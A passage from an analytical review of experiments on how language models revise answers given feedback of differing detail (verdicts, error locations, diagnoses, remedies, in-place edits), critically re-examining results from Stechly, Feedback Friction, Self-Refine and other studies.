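In Blocksworld, describing the first error raised the success rate from 60% to 87%, a difference far too large to be chance. If 40 of the 100 first drafts were right in both runs, as in the single-answer test, the correction rate rose from 33% to 78%. Stechly and colleagues report very little difference between the kinds of feedback, which is true of their other three problems but not of Blocksworld.

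They do not explain the exception, but the difference may lie in how the errors can be repaired. A faulty Blocksworld plan often needs only a local repair. If the plan picks up a block that has another on top of it, the missing condition shows that the upper block has to move first, and the model can insert that move. Graph colouring errors are harder to repair locally. If two connected points are both red, changing one to blue may create a clash with a different neighbour, so correctly identifying one clash gives little help in colouring the whole network.

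Mystery Blocksworld shows that revision can fail even when errors can be repaired locally. Its error messages carry the same logical information as those in Blocksworld, yet GPT-4 solved only 8% of the problems with them. To use a message about a missing condition, the model has to know which action would produce that condition, and the unfamiliar names probably made this much harder. Also, only 4% of the first drafts were correct, compared with 40% in Blocksworld, so many may have contained more errors than GPT-4 could fix in 15 rounds.

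The Blocksworld message named the failed action and explained why it failed, so the result doesn't show that an error pointer alone would have worked as well. A message naming only the action would have tested that. Listing all the errors brought no further benefit, perhaps because many later errors disappear once the model repairs the first.

### Verdicts and selection in GraphInstruct

In a newer experiment, *GraphInstruct* (Wei, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) also found that a verdict accounted for most of the benefit of feedback. Models had to write out networks that met a list of requirements, such as eight connected points, each joined to exactly three others. A program checks the requirements, and the network receives a quality score between 0 and 1 that depends mainly on how well it meets them.

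GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had up to three rounds of revision. Telling it only that some requirement had failed raised its score by 0.046. Naming the kinds of requirement that had failed added 0.008, and giving the required and actual values, such as 15 points wanted and 19 supplied, added another 0.008. The verdict alone produced about 75% of the total gain of 0.061. Retrying without feedback left the score almost unchanged.

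However, the 75% includes more than the effect of the message. After each round, the program kept whichever network, old or new, met more of the requirements. The retries had no such check, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of feedback that a network was wrong from the benefit of discarding worse versions. Having the same program choose among fresh attempts would have separated the two. On most of the problems that Stechly and colleagues used, that kind of selection alone matched the effect of feedback.

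The additional gains from more detailed messages are also small. Wei and colleagues treat differences above 0.005 as meaningful, and the conditions ranked in the same order on all six classes of task. But when they varied the revision limit from 5 to 20 rounds, the score moved between 0.816 and 0.827 with no clear trend, a wider spread than a gain of 0.008 from a more detailed message.

Feedback didn't help with one class of task, generating realistic social, citation or molecular networks. The score stayed between 0.750 and 0.754 in all 24 combinations of feedback and number of rounds. The models already met nearly all the requirements that the program checked, but their output didn't resemble the text of real examples closely enough, and the feedback didn't cover that. Putting three examples in the request raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.744 to 0.798.

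### Planted errors and three levels of comment

Open-ended answers rarely have an exact checker, so Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, introduced known types of error. They started with answers by OpenAI's o3 model to 500 difficult requests, including software, mathematics and logic problems. Gemini 3 Flash then damaged each answer in four ways. It reversed a cause and its effect, deleted an essential detail, replaced a name or number with a plausible wrong one, or reversed a logical condition. One deletion, for example, turned a command that removes inactive accounts into one that removes every account. People who checked 64 of the damaged answers agreed that 92% were wrong.

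Gemini 3 Flash also wrote three comments on each damaged answer in the style of a hurried user. One gave a verdict, one described the problem, and one explained how to fix it. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the answers. In the condition without feedback, they were asked for a better answer with no mention of an error. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, judged whether each revision had fixed the planted error. Its judgments agreed well with human ones (Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

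| Feedback | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Verdict | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Description of the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Remedy | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Each richer message helped both models. Gemini gained about 3 points at each step. Qwen gained 10 points from the verdict, 6 from the description and 15 from the remedy, so nearly half of its improvement came from being given the correct content. Gemini had fewer errors left to fix, but the remedy removed about 40% of each model's remaining errors. The description removed about 30% of them for Gemini and 16% for Qwen, which would make sense if Gemini, the stronger model, was better at working out the repair itself.

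Those proportions are rough. The verdict and description results rest on 400 drafts each, compared with about 2,000 for the other two rows, and have margins of error of about 3 points for Gemini and 5 for Qwen. The experiment also differs from self-revision because neither model wrote the original answers. Gemini had planted the errors it later had to find, which may have made them easier for it to recognise.

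The description of the problem is sometimes a diagnosis and sometimes an error pointer. For a reversed cause, the example given to Gemini was a comment that cause and effect were mixed up, which identifies the fault without locating it. For a swapped name, it was "Are you sure about X?", which only locates the error. Gemini's results by type of error, whose averages differ somewhat from those above, allow a tentative comparison. Describing the problem beat a verdict by 11.5 points on reversed causes, but by only 3.8 on swapped names. The diagnosis may have been more useful than the location, but the gap could also reflect differences between the errors themselves, or chance, since Don-Yehiya and colleagues used only 100 requests for each type.

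In the same breakdown, the verdict lowered the fix rate for reversed causes from 84.8% with no feedback to 79.6%. For the other three types, it raised the rate by about 6 points.

### Judges that miss the correction

Researchers often evaluate revisions by showing a judge model two versions and asking which is better. In this experiment, that method missed much of the benefit of feedback. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred Gemini 3 Flash's revisions made without feedback in 37.8% of comparisons and those made with it in 27.2%, and called the rest ties. Such a preference can be reasonable when both versions have fixed the error, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the 205 cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed it. In these cases, the judge chose the corrected version 54.6% of the time and the one that still contained the error 39.0% of the time.

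The judge could detect the planted errors in a simpler comparison. Given an original answer and a damaged copy that differed in little besides the error, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time for every type of error. Two separate revisions differ in many other ways, and a larger share of the changes made without feedback were to style.

The researchers tried to give the corrected versions the same polish by taking revisions that had missed the error and having the model revise them again, with or without feedback. In 123 cases, only the version that received feedback in the second round fixed the error, and the judge chose it just 34.2% of the time.

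A stronger judge does better, though mainly on errors it could have fixed itself. On 574 pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the corrected version about 81% of the time, while Qwen, judging its own revisions, chose it 67.6% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash was right 87.7% of the time on errors it could fix unaided and 72.2% of the time on those it could fix only with feedback.

The pattern was similar with comments from real users. In 1,000 cases, feedback raised the share of revisions that addressed the user's complaint from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. When only Gemini's revision with feedback had addressed the complaint, the judge chose it in 34% of cases. This evidence is weaker than that from the planted errors, because the automatic test of whether a revision addressed a complaint agreed poorly with human judgments (kappa 0.24) and a user's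 complaint can itself be mistaken.

These results imply that when other studies of revision rely on a judge's overall preference, feedback can appear harmful even if it raised the correction rate.

### Marking the faulty words

The most direct test of location alone comes from Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. They trained a detector, TokenHD, to estimate the probability that each token in a solution belongs to an error. They then asked GPT-4o-mini to correct its own wrong solutions to mathematics problems from Math-500. In every condition, they told the model that its solution was wrong, and in some they also put brackets around the suspect passages without explaining what was wrong. The model had up to three tries, and each new try started from the previous one.

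| Passages marked | Corrected on the first try | Corrected within three tries |
|---|---|---|
| None (verdict only) | 8.5% | 16.9% |
| Paragraphs chosen by the detector | 8.9% | 19.1% |
| Tokens chosen by the detector | 11.4% | 19.9% |
| Errors in the reference labels ("oracle") | 14.4% | 20.3% |

These percentages are all consistent with a set of 236 wrong drafts. If that was the number, the model corrected 47 drafts when given the detector's marks and 40 when given only the verdict. Min and colleagues call the improvement significant but report no statistical test, and a difference of seven drafts could easily be due to chance.

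The detector achieved 98% of the correction rate obtained with the reference labels, which is less impressive than it sounds because the verdict alone achieved 83%. The reference labels added eight corrections to the verdict's 40, and the detector's marks added seven. Even with the reference labels, GPT-4o-mini failed to correct about 80% of its wrong solutions, so a better detector could have added very little in this experiment. The reference labels came from GPT-5 and o3, so they are not quite oracle locations, although human raters gave annotations of mathematics and science solutions an average of 4.6 out of 5.

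Location made more difference on the first try, when the reference labels led to 34 corrections and the verdict led to 20. Over the next two tries, the verdict led to another 20 and the labels to another 14. For these solutions, good pointers seem mainly to have made corrections happen sooner.

The study did not test fresh attempts under the same conditions, but its other results allow an estimate. GPT-4o-mini also generated ten new solutions to each problem, and at least one was right for 133 of the 236 problems (56.4%). Even if only one of the ten is right, three chosen at random will include it 30% of the time. Three fresh attempts should solve at least 0.3 × 133, or about 40 problems, as many as the model corrected after a verdict.

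The real number is probably higher. For 61 problems, the right answer won a majority vote among the ten, so it must usually have appeared more than once. If it appeared twice for each of those and once for each of the other 72, three attempts would solve about 54. That is more than the 48 corrected with the reference labels, so GPT-4o-mini might have done better by discarding the faulty draft than by revising it with the errors marked.

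### Step-level against outcome-level critique

*Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, 2026) reports much larger benefits from localized criticism. In its method, Verbal Process Supervision, a critic reads the whole solution and labels each step correct, partly correct or incorrect, adding a correction where needed. The critic is usually a stronger model, or the same model set to reason for longer. The solver then rewrites its solution, and the cycle repeats for up to four rounds.

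Chen compares this with a version of Reflexion, a 2023 method in which a model receives a written comment on a failed attempt before trying again. In Chen's version, the critic sees only the final answer and writes two or three sentences that must not mention any particular step.

| Benchmark | No critique | Reflexion | Step-level critique, one round | Step-level critique, best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
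| GPQA Diamond (science, 198 questions) | 92.8% | 86.4% | 87.9% | 94.9% (four rounds) |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics, 30 problems) | 26.7% | 80.0% | 63.3% | 90.0% (three rounds) |
| LiveCodeBench V6 (programming) | – | 37.9% | 38.5% | 50.0% (four rounds) |

At its best, step-level critique leads Reflexion by 8.5, 10.0 and 12.1 points, and Chen attributes this to the granularity of the criticism. But the step-level critic can also follow the solver's reasoning, which Reflexion's critic doesn't see. Its criticism also contains much more than the error's location. In Chen's example, the critic tells the solver that steps 1 to 4 are correct, that step 5 counts one element twice, and that it should subtract 1, which the solver could do without understanding the error.

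The choice of round also favours step-level critique. Chen reports its best result from four rounds on each benchmark and does not state how many rounds Reflexion had. After one round, step-level critique leads by 1.5 points on the science questions and 0.6 points on programming, but trails by 16.7 points on mathematics. All the results come from single runs, and a 10-point lead on a set of 30 problems is a difference of three problems.

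On the science questions, Reflexion scored 6.4 points below the unaided solver and step-level critique scored 2.1 points above it, so most of the gap between them comes from Reflexion lowering the score. Chen acknowledges that the 2.1-point gain is within the variation expected from a single run.

The unaided AIME score of 26.7% is also hard to reconcile with the other results in the table. A majority vote over five independent answers from the same solver scored 88.9%, almost as high as step-level critique. The right answer usually needs at least two of the five votes to win, so single attempts should have averaged 36% or more. The claimed 63-point gain over the unaided solver is therefore probably too large.

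Even the best round of step-level critique fell below the unaided score in 5 of the 11 cases that had one for comparison. The worst results were in programming, where Nemotron-3-Super fell from 78.9% to 15.4%. Chen suggests that criticism in words can't reveal errors that appear only when a program runs. That could explain why scores didn't improve, but a fall of more than 60 points means the revisions broke many working programs.

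### What each part of the message adds

Most of these experiments change more than one part of the message at once. The table below sorts the comparisons by what the richer message added.

| Reviser and task | Information added | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Math-500, reference labels instead of a verdict | Location | +5.9 points on the first try, +3.4 within three |
| GPT-4, Game of 24, value of the expression instead of a verdict | Diagnosis | +2 points |
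| GPT-4, graph colouring, first error instead of a verdict | Location and diagnosis | −1 point |
| GPT-4, Blocksworld, first error instead of a verdict | Location and diagnosis | +27 points |
| Planted errors, description instead of a verdict | Location or diagnosis, depending on the error | +3.1 (Gemini 3 Flash), +6.4 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Planted errors, remedy instead of a description | Remedy | +2.8 (Gemini 3 Flash), +14.9 (Qwen3-8B) |

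Only the Math-500 experiment isolates the effect of location, and the benefit was small. Many of those solutions were probably short enough for the model to reread in full, so a pointer saved it little searching. A pointer may help more in a longer draft. The backtracking results of Tyen and colleagues also suggest this, although in their method a program used the location and the model never saw it.

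The value of a diagnosis depends on whether the model can work out a repair from it, as the two versions of Blocksworld show. A remedy removes most of that work, which is why it helped Qwen so much. But success after a remedy is weak evidence that a model can correct its mistakes, since it may only have copied the content it was given. Other comparisons also mix these parts, including the three levels of feedback in *Feedback Friction* (2025) and the contrast between specific and generic feedback in *Self-Refine* (2023).

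Separating the effect of location from that of diagnosis would require testing four messages about the same draft. For the pens problem in the first section, they could be "The answer is wrong", "The first error is in step 2", "A multiplication is wrong" and "The multiplication in step 2 is wrong". None of the experiments above used all four. Giving both location and diagnosis may well add less than their separate benefits combined, because each partly supplies the other. For example, a diagnosis of faulty multiplication rules out the subtraction in step 4.

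## When accurate feedback is not acted on

Even the fullest of those four messages, which correctly states where the error is and what it is, can be followed by a wrong revision. After reading that the multiplication in step 2 is wrong, a model might return the same $154, replace it with another wrong figure such as $142, or write the correct $144 but still subtract the $38.50 discount it had calculated from $154.

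A model incorporates correct feedback when it makes the indicated change. It can do this and still reach the wrong answer, for example by correcting step 2 to $144 but keeping the old discount. It can also get the bill right without using the feedback, by starting again. Even when Don-Yehiya and colleagues told Qwen3-8B how to fix planted errors, it left about a fifth of them in place.

### Accuracy that levels off too early

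Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tested incorporation by giving the author of the feedback the correct answer and, where one existed, a worked solution. A model answered a question, received feedback if it was wrong, and tried again with all its earlier attempts in view, for about ten rounds. The feedback came at three levels:

- a verdict that the answer was incorrect, with a request to try again
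- a reflection written by the same model, which could see the correct answer while writing it
- a reflection written by a stronger model with the same information

Both feedback writers were instructed to explain which steps were wrong or how to reach the answer, so a reflection could locate an error, diagnose it and give part of the remedy. A program then masked the final answer. The second and third levels used different feedback writers with the same information.

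The models included Llama 3.3, two Llama 4 models, and Claude 3.7 with and without extended reasoning. The nine tasks covered competition mathematics, trivia, multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, and multiplication of five-digit numbers. Accuracy levelled off below the ceiling the researchers estimated for a model that used all its feedback. The shortfall was 15% to 25% on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems and 3% to 8% on the GPQA science questions.

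The researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini classify why Claude 3.7 left some problems unsolved. It attributed 63% to 100% of the failures, depending on the task, to the model not following the feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the labels they checked. But some of these percentages are based on very few problems. For Claude 3.7 with extended reasoning on GPQA, the split of 85.7% to 14.3% is consistent with only seven unsolved questions.

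The paper's name for this kind of failure, "resistance", also implies more than the labels can establish. On the multiplication problems, the program masked the partial products as well as the final answer, so a model could follow the advice faithfully and still miscalculate. The multiple-choice results are stronger evidence that models failed to act on feedback. A GPQA question has four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt. If a question was still unsolved after ten rounds, the model must have repeated options or made attempts with no valid answer, so it had failed to act even on being told that its answer was wrong.

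One of the paper's examples shows that a repeated answer can be reasonable. When asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, Llama 4 Scout chose wheat, citing the plant breeder Norman Borlaug. It then received feedback to look for an earlier crop, with no evidence for one, and chose wheat again. Histories of the Green Revolution usually start with Borlaug's work on wheat, so the model's answer may be better supported than the one in the answer key.

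*Feedback Friction* tests several explanations for why models resist feedback. Llama 3.3 was no more resistant on questions about well-known subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Problems that needed more reasoning steps did not produce noticeably more resistance, and different models kept failing on different questions.

The evidence on confidence changed between versions of the paper. An early analysis measured confidence by the average probability of the tokens in the first answer to a multiplication problem, and found no relation to later improvement. The published abstract reports that confidence predicts resistance to feedback when measured by semantic entropy, which is low when a model's repeated answers to a question agree in meaning. Semantic entropy is more relevant here because token probabilities depend partly on wording, whereas low semantic entropy means that one answer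 dominates, and the model is likely to repeat that answer regardless of the feedback.

If so, forcing the model away from its old answers should help. For the Llama 4 models, raising the temperature a little each round brought almost no improvement, but sampling 25 answers and discarding those already rejected brought substantial gains. Accuracy still fell short of the ceiling. On the multiple-choice tasks, part of the gain comes from eliminating wrong options, as in the Thought-ICS results on GPQA.

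### A complete list of faults after every revision

The feedback in these experiments was still prose written by a model, and some of it was vague or wrong. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead used a program that checks a text and reports every remaining violation. The same program decides whether the text passes, so its feedback is always correct and complete. Each of 19 models wrote a draft and could then revise it up to eight times, with its earlier drafts and the reports on them in its input.

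The researchers used 480 tasks of each of three kinds. Exact-length tasks require a draft to have a precise number of words, from 10 to 500, and to include certain words or phrases. Lexical tasks require particular words, sometimes at a given position or at the end of a given sentence. Compositional tasks set the number of sentences and either forbid certain words or limit the length of each sentence. A draft passes only if it meets all of the task's requirements.

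The reports are exact but not always localized. When a draft is too long, the program gives the current word count, the target and the number of words to delete, but the model chooses which words to cut. A report that a word is missing from a particular position does give a location.

Average success across the three kinds of task ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest model, to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%, so the failure to act on accurate feedback is not universal. Success did not consistently increase with model size or with newer releases. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, averaged 75.8%, slightly more than GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and more than Llama 3.1 70B.

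A high final score could be partly due to good first drafts. Because the program stops once a draft passes, the scores before and after revision give the correction rate directly.

| Model | Exact length: first draft → final | Correction rate | Lexical: first draft → final | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% → 99.6% | over 99% | 71.9% → 99.8% | over 99% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% → 99.0% | 99% | 52.9% → 98.8% | 97% |
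| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% → 96.2% | 96% | 51.3% → 82.3% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% → 79.4% | 79% | 33.3% → 50.8% | 26% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.8% → 70.1% | 70% | 44.8% → 54.8% | 18% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3% → 15.6% | 14% | 28.3% → 43.3% | 21% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% → 1.5% | 1% | 22.7% → 24.2% | 2% |

Almost all the success on exact-length tasks came from revision, because hardly any first drafts had the right number of words. On the lexical tasks, Llama corrected only about a quarter of its failed drafts and DeepSeek about a fifth, although the program's feedback identified exactly which requirements they had missed. The compositional tasks reveal less about how well the strongest models revise. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, passed 96.5% of them before any revision.

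The strongest models also needed several attempts. After one revision, GPT-5.6 Sol had corrected only about 29% of its failed exact-length drafts and Claude Opus 5 about 38%, although both had received the number of words to add or remove. Their near-perfect final scores depended on receiving a new count after every attempt and continuing to revise in response.

To test revision separately from drafting, the researchers gave pairs of small models the same drafts to revise for 240 exact-length tasks. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 14B, Gemma 2 9B and GLM-4 9B, once on Llama's drafts and once on the other model's. Llama's success rate was 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points higher in all six comparisons. On GLM-4's drafts, Llama succeeded in 85.4% of cases and GLM-4 in 8.3%. Llama did better with each of the other models' drafts than with its own, so its advantage did not come from having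 easier drafts.

In a further test of single edits, the researchers took fixed texts and varied the target length so that the program's feedback called for adding or cutting 1 to 50 words. Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction 90% of the time, compared with 47% for Qwen3 8B, which left the word count unchanged in half of its edits. This difference appeared only after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Before it, the two models' rates were 31% and 39%. A larger Qwen model with 30 billion parameters typically left the length unchanged when asked for anything between cutting 10 words and adding 20.

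Good single edits were not enough, however. Gemma 2 9B's typical edit was close to the requested size, but the model succeeded on only 29.6% of exact-length tasks. Llama's edits increased the error 21% of the time, more often than Qwen3 8B's, but Llama rarely stopped changing the text. In the first four rounds, only 2.4% of its revisions repeated an earlier draft and failed, compared with 17.2% for Gemma and 66.8% for Qwen3 8B.

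Two features of the set-up limit what these scores show about the models. The researchers switched off extended reasoning for the locally run models where they could, which may have lowered the Qwen3 series' scores. The program also checks only countable requirements, so a text could pass while reading worse than the draft it replaced.

### Repeated drafts and cleared dialogue

In most failed runs, the model repeated an earlier draft exactly. This happened at least once in 84.8% of the failed exact-length runs, 78.7% of the failed lexical runs and 90.2% of the failed compositional runs. In each group, about half or more of the failed runs ended with the same draft three times in a row, although the model had received a correct list of the draft's errors before each repetition.

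The locally run models always chose the most probable next token, which makes repetition more likely, but this does not seem to explain their low success. In a check on 60 tasks, switching to random sampling barely changed Llama's success rate, from 83.3% to 83.9%, and lowered Qwen3 14B's from 18.3% to 13.3%.

Runs with more repetition were less likely to succeed later. Jiang, Liu and colleagues analyzed exact-length runs that were still failing after four revisions, adjusting for the size of the remaining error and the model's earlier progress. They estimated that the odds of later success for a run made up entirely of repeats were about 5% of those for a run with none. They also continued 144 failed runs for up to 32 revisions, and only 12 succeeded, 10 of which were Llama's.

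The repeats might cause the problem, since each one adds another copy of the faulty text to the model's input. To test this, the researchers stopped runs at a repeated draft and continued them in two ways, one with the whole dialogue and the other with only the task, the current draft and the latest report. The main test used 83 such stopping points from Llama 3.1 8B and 120 from GLM-4 9B.

| Outcome | Change for Llama 3.1 8B | Change for GLM-4 9B |
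|---|---|---|
| Next draft is new | +42.2 points | +49.2 points |
| Next edit is in the right direction | +32.5 points | +25.0 points |
| Next edit reduces the error | +18.1 points | +24.2 points |
| Run eventually succeeds | +10.8 points | +5.0 points |

Clearing the dialogue helped the next edit far more than the final result. Successes rose from 9 to 18 out of 83 for Llama and from 4 to 10 out of 120 for GLM-4, so most runs still failed. Even Llama's gain is uncertain, since a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time under an exact test.

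With other models and tasks, the effect on the next draft sometimes reversed. Across 868 states from Gemma, Qwen3 14B and Falcon-H1 7B, clearing the dialogue changed the share of new drafts by between −60.6 and +36.0 points. One reason for the reversals is that some models had repeated their first draft at the first revision. Removing the later dialogue recreates the input that produced the repeat, so a model that always picks the most probable token will produce it again. Leaving out those cases reversed some of the negative effects. Final success changed by only −1.4 to +6.2 points in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, and the ninth contained just 11 states.

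### Writing the correction into the draft

*In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary follow-up messages, which leave the faulty passage in the input, with a method that removes it. The user replaces the faulty passage in the model's draft, deletes the text that depended on it, and has the model continue from there. In the pens draft, the user would change $154 to $144, delete steps 3 and 4, and let the model write them again. This resembles backtracking, except that the user supplies the corrected step, so the model does not have to produce it.

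In most of the experiments, GPT-5-mini simulated the user. It had access to the correct answer, and it described the earliest serious error and suggested a fix without giving the final answer. For in-place feedback, a second copy of GPT-5-mini turned that comment into an edit. A halfway version gave the model the edited draft in a new message, with the old dialogue still above it. The table shows the share of problems solved at some point within nine rounds of feedback.

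| Model and problems | First draft | Follow-up messages | Edited draft in a message | In-place feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-hard | 55.0% | 86.2% | 85.8% | 92.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B, MATH-hard | 49.2% | 82.8% | 84.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 10.3% | 46.0% | 61.1% | 69.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B, GPQA | 5.6% | 27.0% | 51.6% | 53.2% |

In-place feedback performed best in every row, but not always for the same reason. On GPQA, which these experiments used without answer options, most of the improvement came from the edit itself. Gemma solved only two more of the 126 questions when it continued directly from the edited text than when it received that text in a message. On the MATH-hard problems, Qwen did not improve when it received the edited draft in a message, but it gained 7 points when it continued directly from the draft.

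Part of the improvement also comes from GPT-5-mini's own ability to incorporate feedback, since it is stronger than the models it was helping and had already turned the comment into corrected text. Its edits were unreliable, however. Another model judged only 40.6% of its edits to Gemma's MATH-hard solutions appropriate, and most of the others fixed too little or deleted too much. GPT-5-mini rewrote text beyond the scope of the feedback in just 1.6% of cases.

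A version without suggested fixes reduces this problem and comes closer to testing an error pointer. The feedback identified the faulty part of the answer but did not explain how to correct it. In-place feedback still scored higher than follow-up messages, with 23.0% against 15.9% for Qwen on GPQA and 72.2% against 67.0% for Gemma on MATH-hard. Removing the suggested fix made a larger difference. With follow-up messages, it cut Qwen's GPQA score from 46.0% to 15.9%, only 5.6 points above its first drafts. On questions this hard, telling a small model which part was wrong helped little without some indication of how to correct it.

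### Keeping, accepting and extending corrections

Choi and colleagues used logic puzzles called ZebraLogic to examine what happens between one draft and the next. Each puzzle asks the model to fill a grid, for example with the name, drink and hobby of the person in each house. A solver finds the wrong cells and reports up to four per round, giving both the cell and its correct value, such as the name of the person in House 1. This feedback contains a location, a diagnosis and a remedy, and the model has only to copy the value and work out what follows. The researchers measured three things:

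- The correctness-preserving ratio is the share of right cells that stay right.
- The feedback acceptance ratio is the share of cells named in the feedback that become right.
- The correction-through-reasoning ratio is the share of wrong cells not named in the feedback that also become right.

Suppose a draft has 8 right cells and 12 wrong ones, and the feedback names 4 of the wrong ones. If the next draft keeps 7 of the right cells, corrects 3 of the named ones and corrects 2 of the other 8, the ratios are 0.88, 0.75 and 0.25. A single accuracy figure would show only that the number of right cells rose from 8 to 12.

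When feedback came in follow-up messages, the three small models kept more than 90% of their correct cells throughout. But they accepted less of the feedback as the dialogue grew, with the sharpest drop between the fifth and ninth rounds, and they eventually corrected fewer than 10% of the errors that the feedback did not name. Their main weakness was therefore that they copied errors from their old grids, even in cells whose correct values they had just received.

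Selection may explain part of the decline, since the cells still wrong in late rounds include those that earlier feedback had failed to fix. To isolate the effect of the dialogue, the researchers regenerated each draft with only the puzzle, the previous draft and the latest feedback in the input. The full dialogue helped models keep correct cells, but in Gemma and Llama it reduced corrections of errors not covered by the feedback. Its effect on acceptance varied by model, which is consistent with the mixed results of clearing the dialogue in the word-count experiments.

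In every round, models given in-place feedback corrected more cells that the feedback had not named, and in later rounds they also accepted more of the feedback. By the end, Qwen had completed 92.2% of the puzzles with in-place feedback and 69.0% with follow-up messages, while Llama 3.1 8B had completed 79.0% and 65.2%, respectively. Acceptance was higher partly because the edit puts the correct value into the draft before the model continues. Even so, the models sometimes returned to a corrected cell later in their reasoning and overwrote it.

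In-place feedback had a smaller advantage for larger models. After four rounds on GPQA, it led follow-up messages by 16.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B but by only 2.4 points for the 70-billion-parameter version. Choi and colleagues suggest that larger models had less room to improve and had been better trained to follow instructions. Limited room to improve can't explain the 2.4-point gap, since the larger Llama had solved only about half of the questions. On the logic puzzles, when the solver named only two cells per round, the larger Llama did slightly worse with in-place feedback than with follow-up messages, completing 47.5% instead of 49.2%.

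The researchers could not test the leading commercial models, because most providers do not let users edit a model's answer and have the model continue from the edit. Such models may gain less from the method, given how reliably GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 acted on word counts.

A small study with people supports the results on smaller models. Fifteen authors of scientific papers used Gemma 3 27B to summarize papers they knew well, and corrected the summaries by follow-up message, by direct edit, or by whichever they preferred for each change. They rated direct editing above messages on all five questions, with the largest difference in fatigue. They complained that when they used messages, the model repeated mistakes, changed passages they had not mentioned, and lost edits it had already accepted. They rated the mixed method highest because direct editing helped little when they knew a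 passage was wrong but not how to rewrite it.

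## Critique and revision of open-ended text

Some texts have faults that can't be traced to any one passage. A draft email that reads "Send me the data ASAP" is rude, and a critic could underline "ASAP", but deleting it would leave the message just as curt. The tone comes from the whole sentence, and a polite version would share few words with the draft. For faults like these, as for omissions, a critic has to name a quality or a requirement instead of pointing to a specific passage.

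### The Self-Refine loop

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used this email to introduce a method in which one model acts as writer, critic and reviser:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. The same model receives the request and the draft, along with a few examples of good feedback, and writes feedback on the draft.
3. It rewrites the draft with all its earlier drafts and feedback in the input.
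4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the feedback signals that the draft is good enough, for at most four rounds.

Madaan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks, and some of the largest gains came on tasks where quality is a matter of preference. For dialogue replies, judges preferred GPT-4's revised version in 74.6% of comparisons and its first draft in 25.4%. They report the difference, 49.2 points, as the improvement, but both figures are shares of the same comparisons, so revisions no better than the drafts would have scored 50%. On school-level mathematics, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The models rarely noticed errors there, and in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good.

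People preferred the revised text to all four of a set of fresh ChatGPT answers, so extra attempts alone don't explain the preference. But preference is a weak test of whether a revision removed a fault, because judges can favour polish over correction, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues found with planted errors.

On three of the tasks, the researchers compared the method's usual feedback with generic feedback and with no feedback. The first row of the table gives the percentage of programs that the model made faster, and the other two rows show how often judges preferred the result.

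| Task | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs (ChatGPT) | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text (ChatGPT) | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing acronyms (GPT-3.5) | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

Specific feedback scored highest on all three tasks, but beat generic feedback by a wide margin only on sentiment. Generic feedback achieved 44% of specific feedback's gain over no feedback on programs, 71% on acronyms and 72% on sentiment. The sentiment score without feedback was zero, probably because the procedure broke down, so it is weak evidence of how much feedback improves a working revision.

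The margins also can't show the value of location. Madaan and colleagues wanted feedback to be "specific", identifying phrases to change, and "actionable", proposing a change likely to help. In their example for a slow program, the feedback identifies a loop as the cause and recommends a formula in its place, so one message combines an error pointer, a diagnosis and a remedy. The generic version is only a request for better efficiency. In their dialogue example, the feedback on a dull reply about table tennis is that it gives no information about the game, which is a useful diagnosis but doesn't identify a phrase to change.

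The researchers also read 70 revisions of programs and mathematics solutions, half of them failures. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of the failures and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. The model mishandled good feedback in only 6%. This differs from the failures in *Feedback Friction*, where the critic had the right answer and the reviser often ignored good advice. A model that criticises its own work seems to fail earlier, by writing bad advice. However, the feedback was also partly wrong in 33% of the successful revisions.

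### Revising with and without a critique

If critiques are often wrong, a model might do as well by rewriting the draft directly. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, using summaries of one aspect of a text. They trained models of five sizes on human examples of summaries, critiques, and revisions made with or without a critique. In one example, the summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, the critique is that it should mention the video game setting, and the revision adds the game's name, Minecraft. Most of the models' critiques concerned missing content like this, so they could include a remedy, but there were no faulty words to mark.

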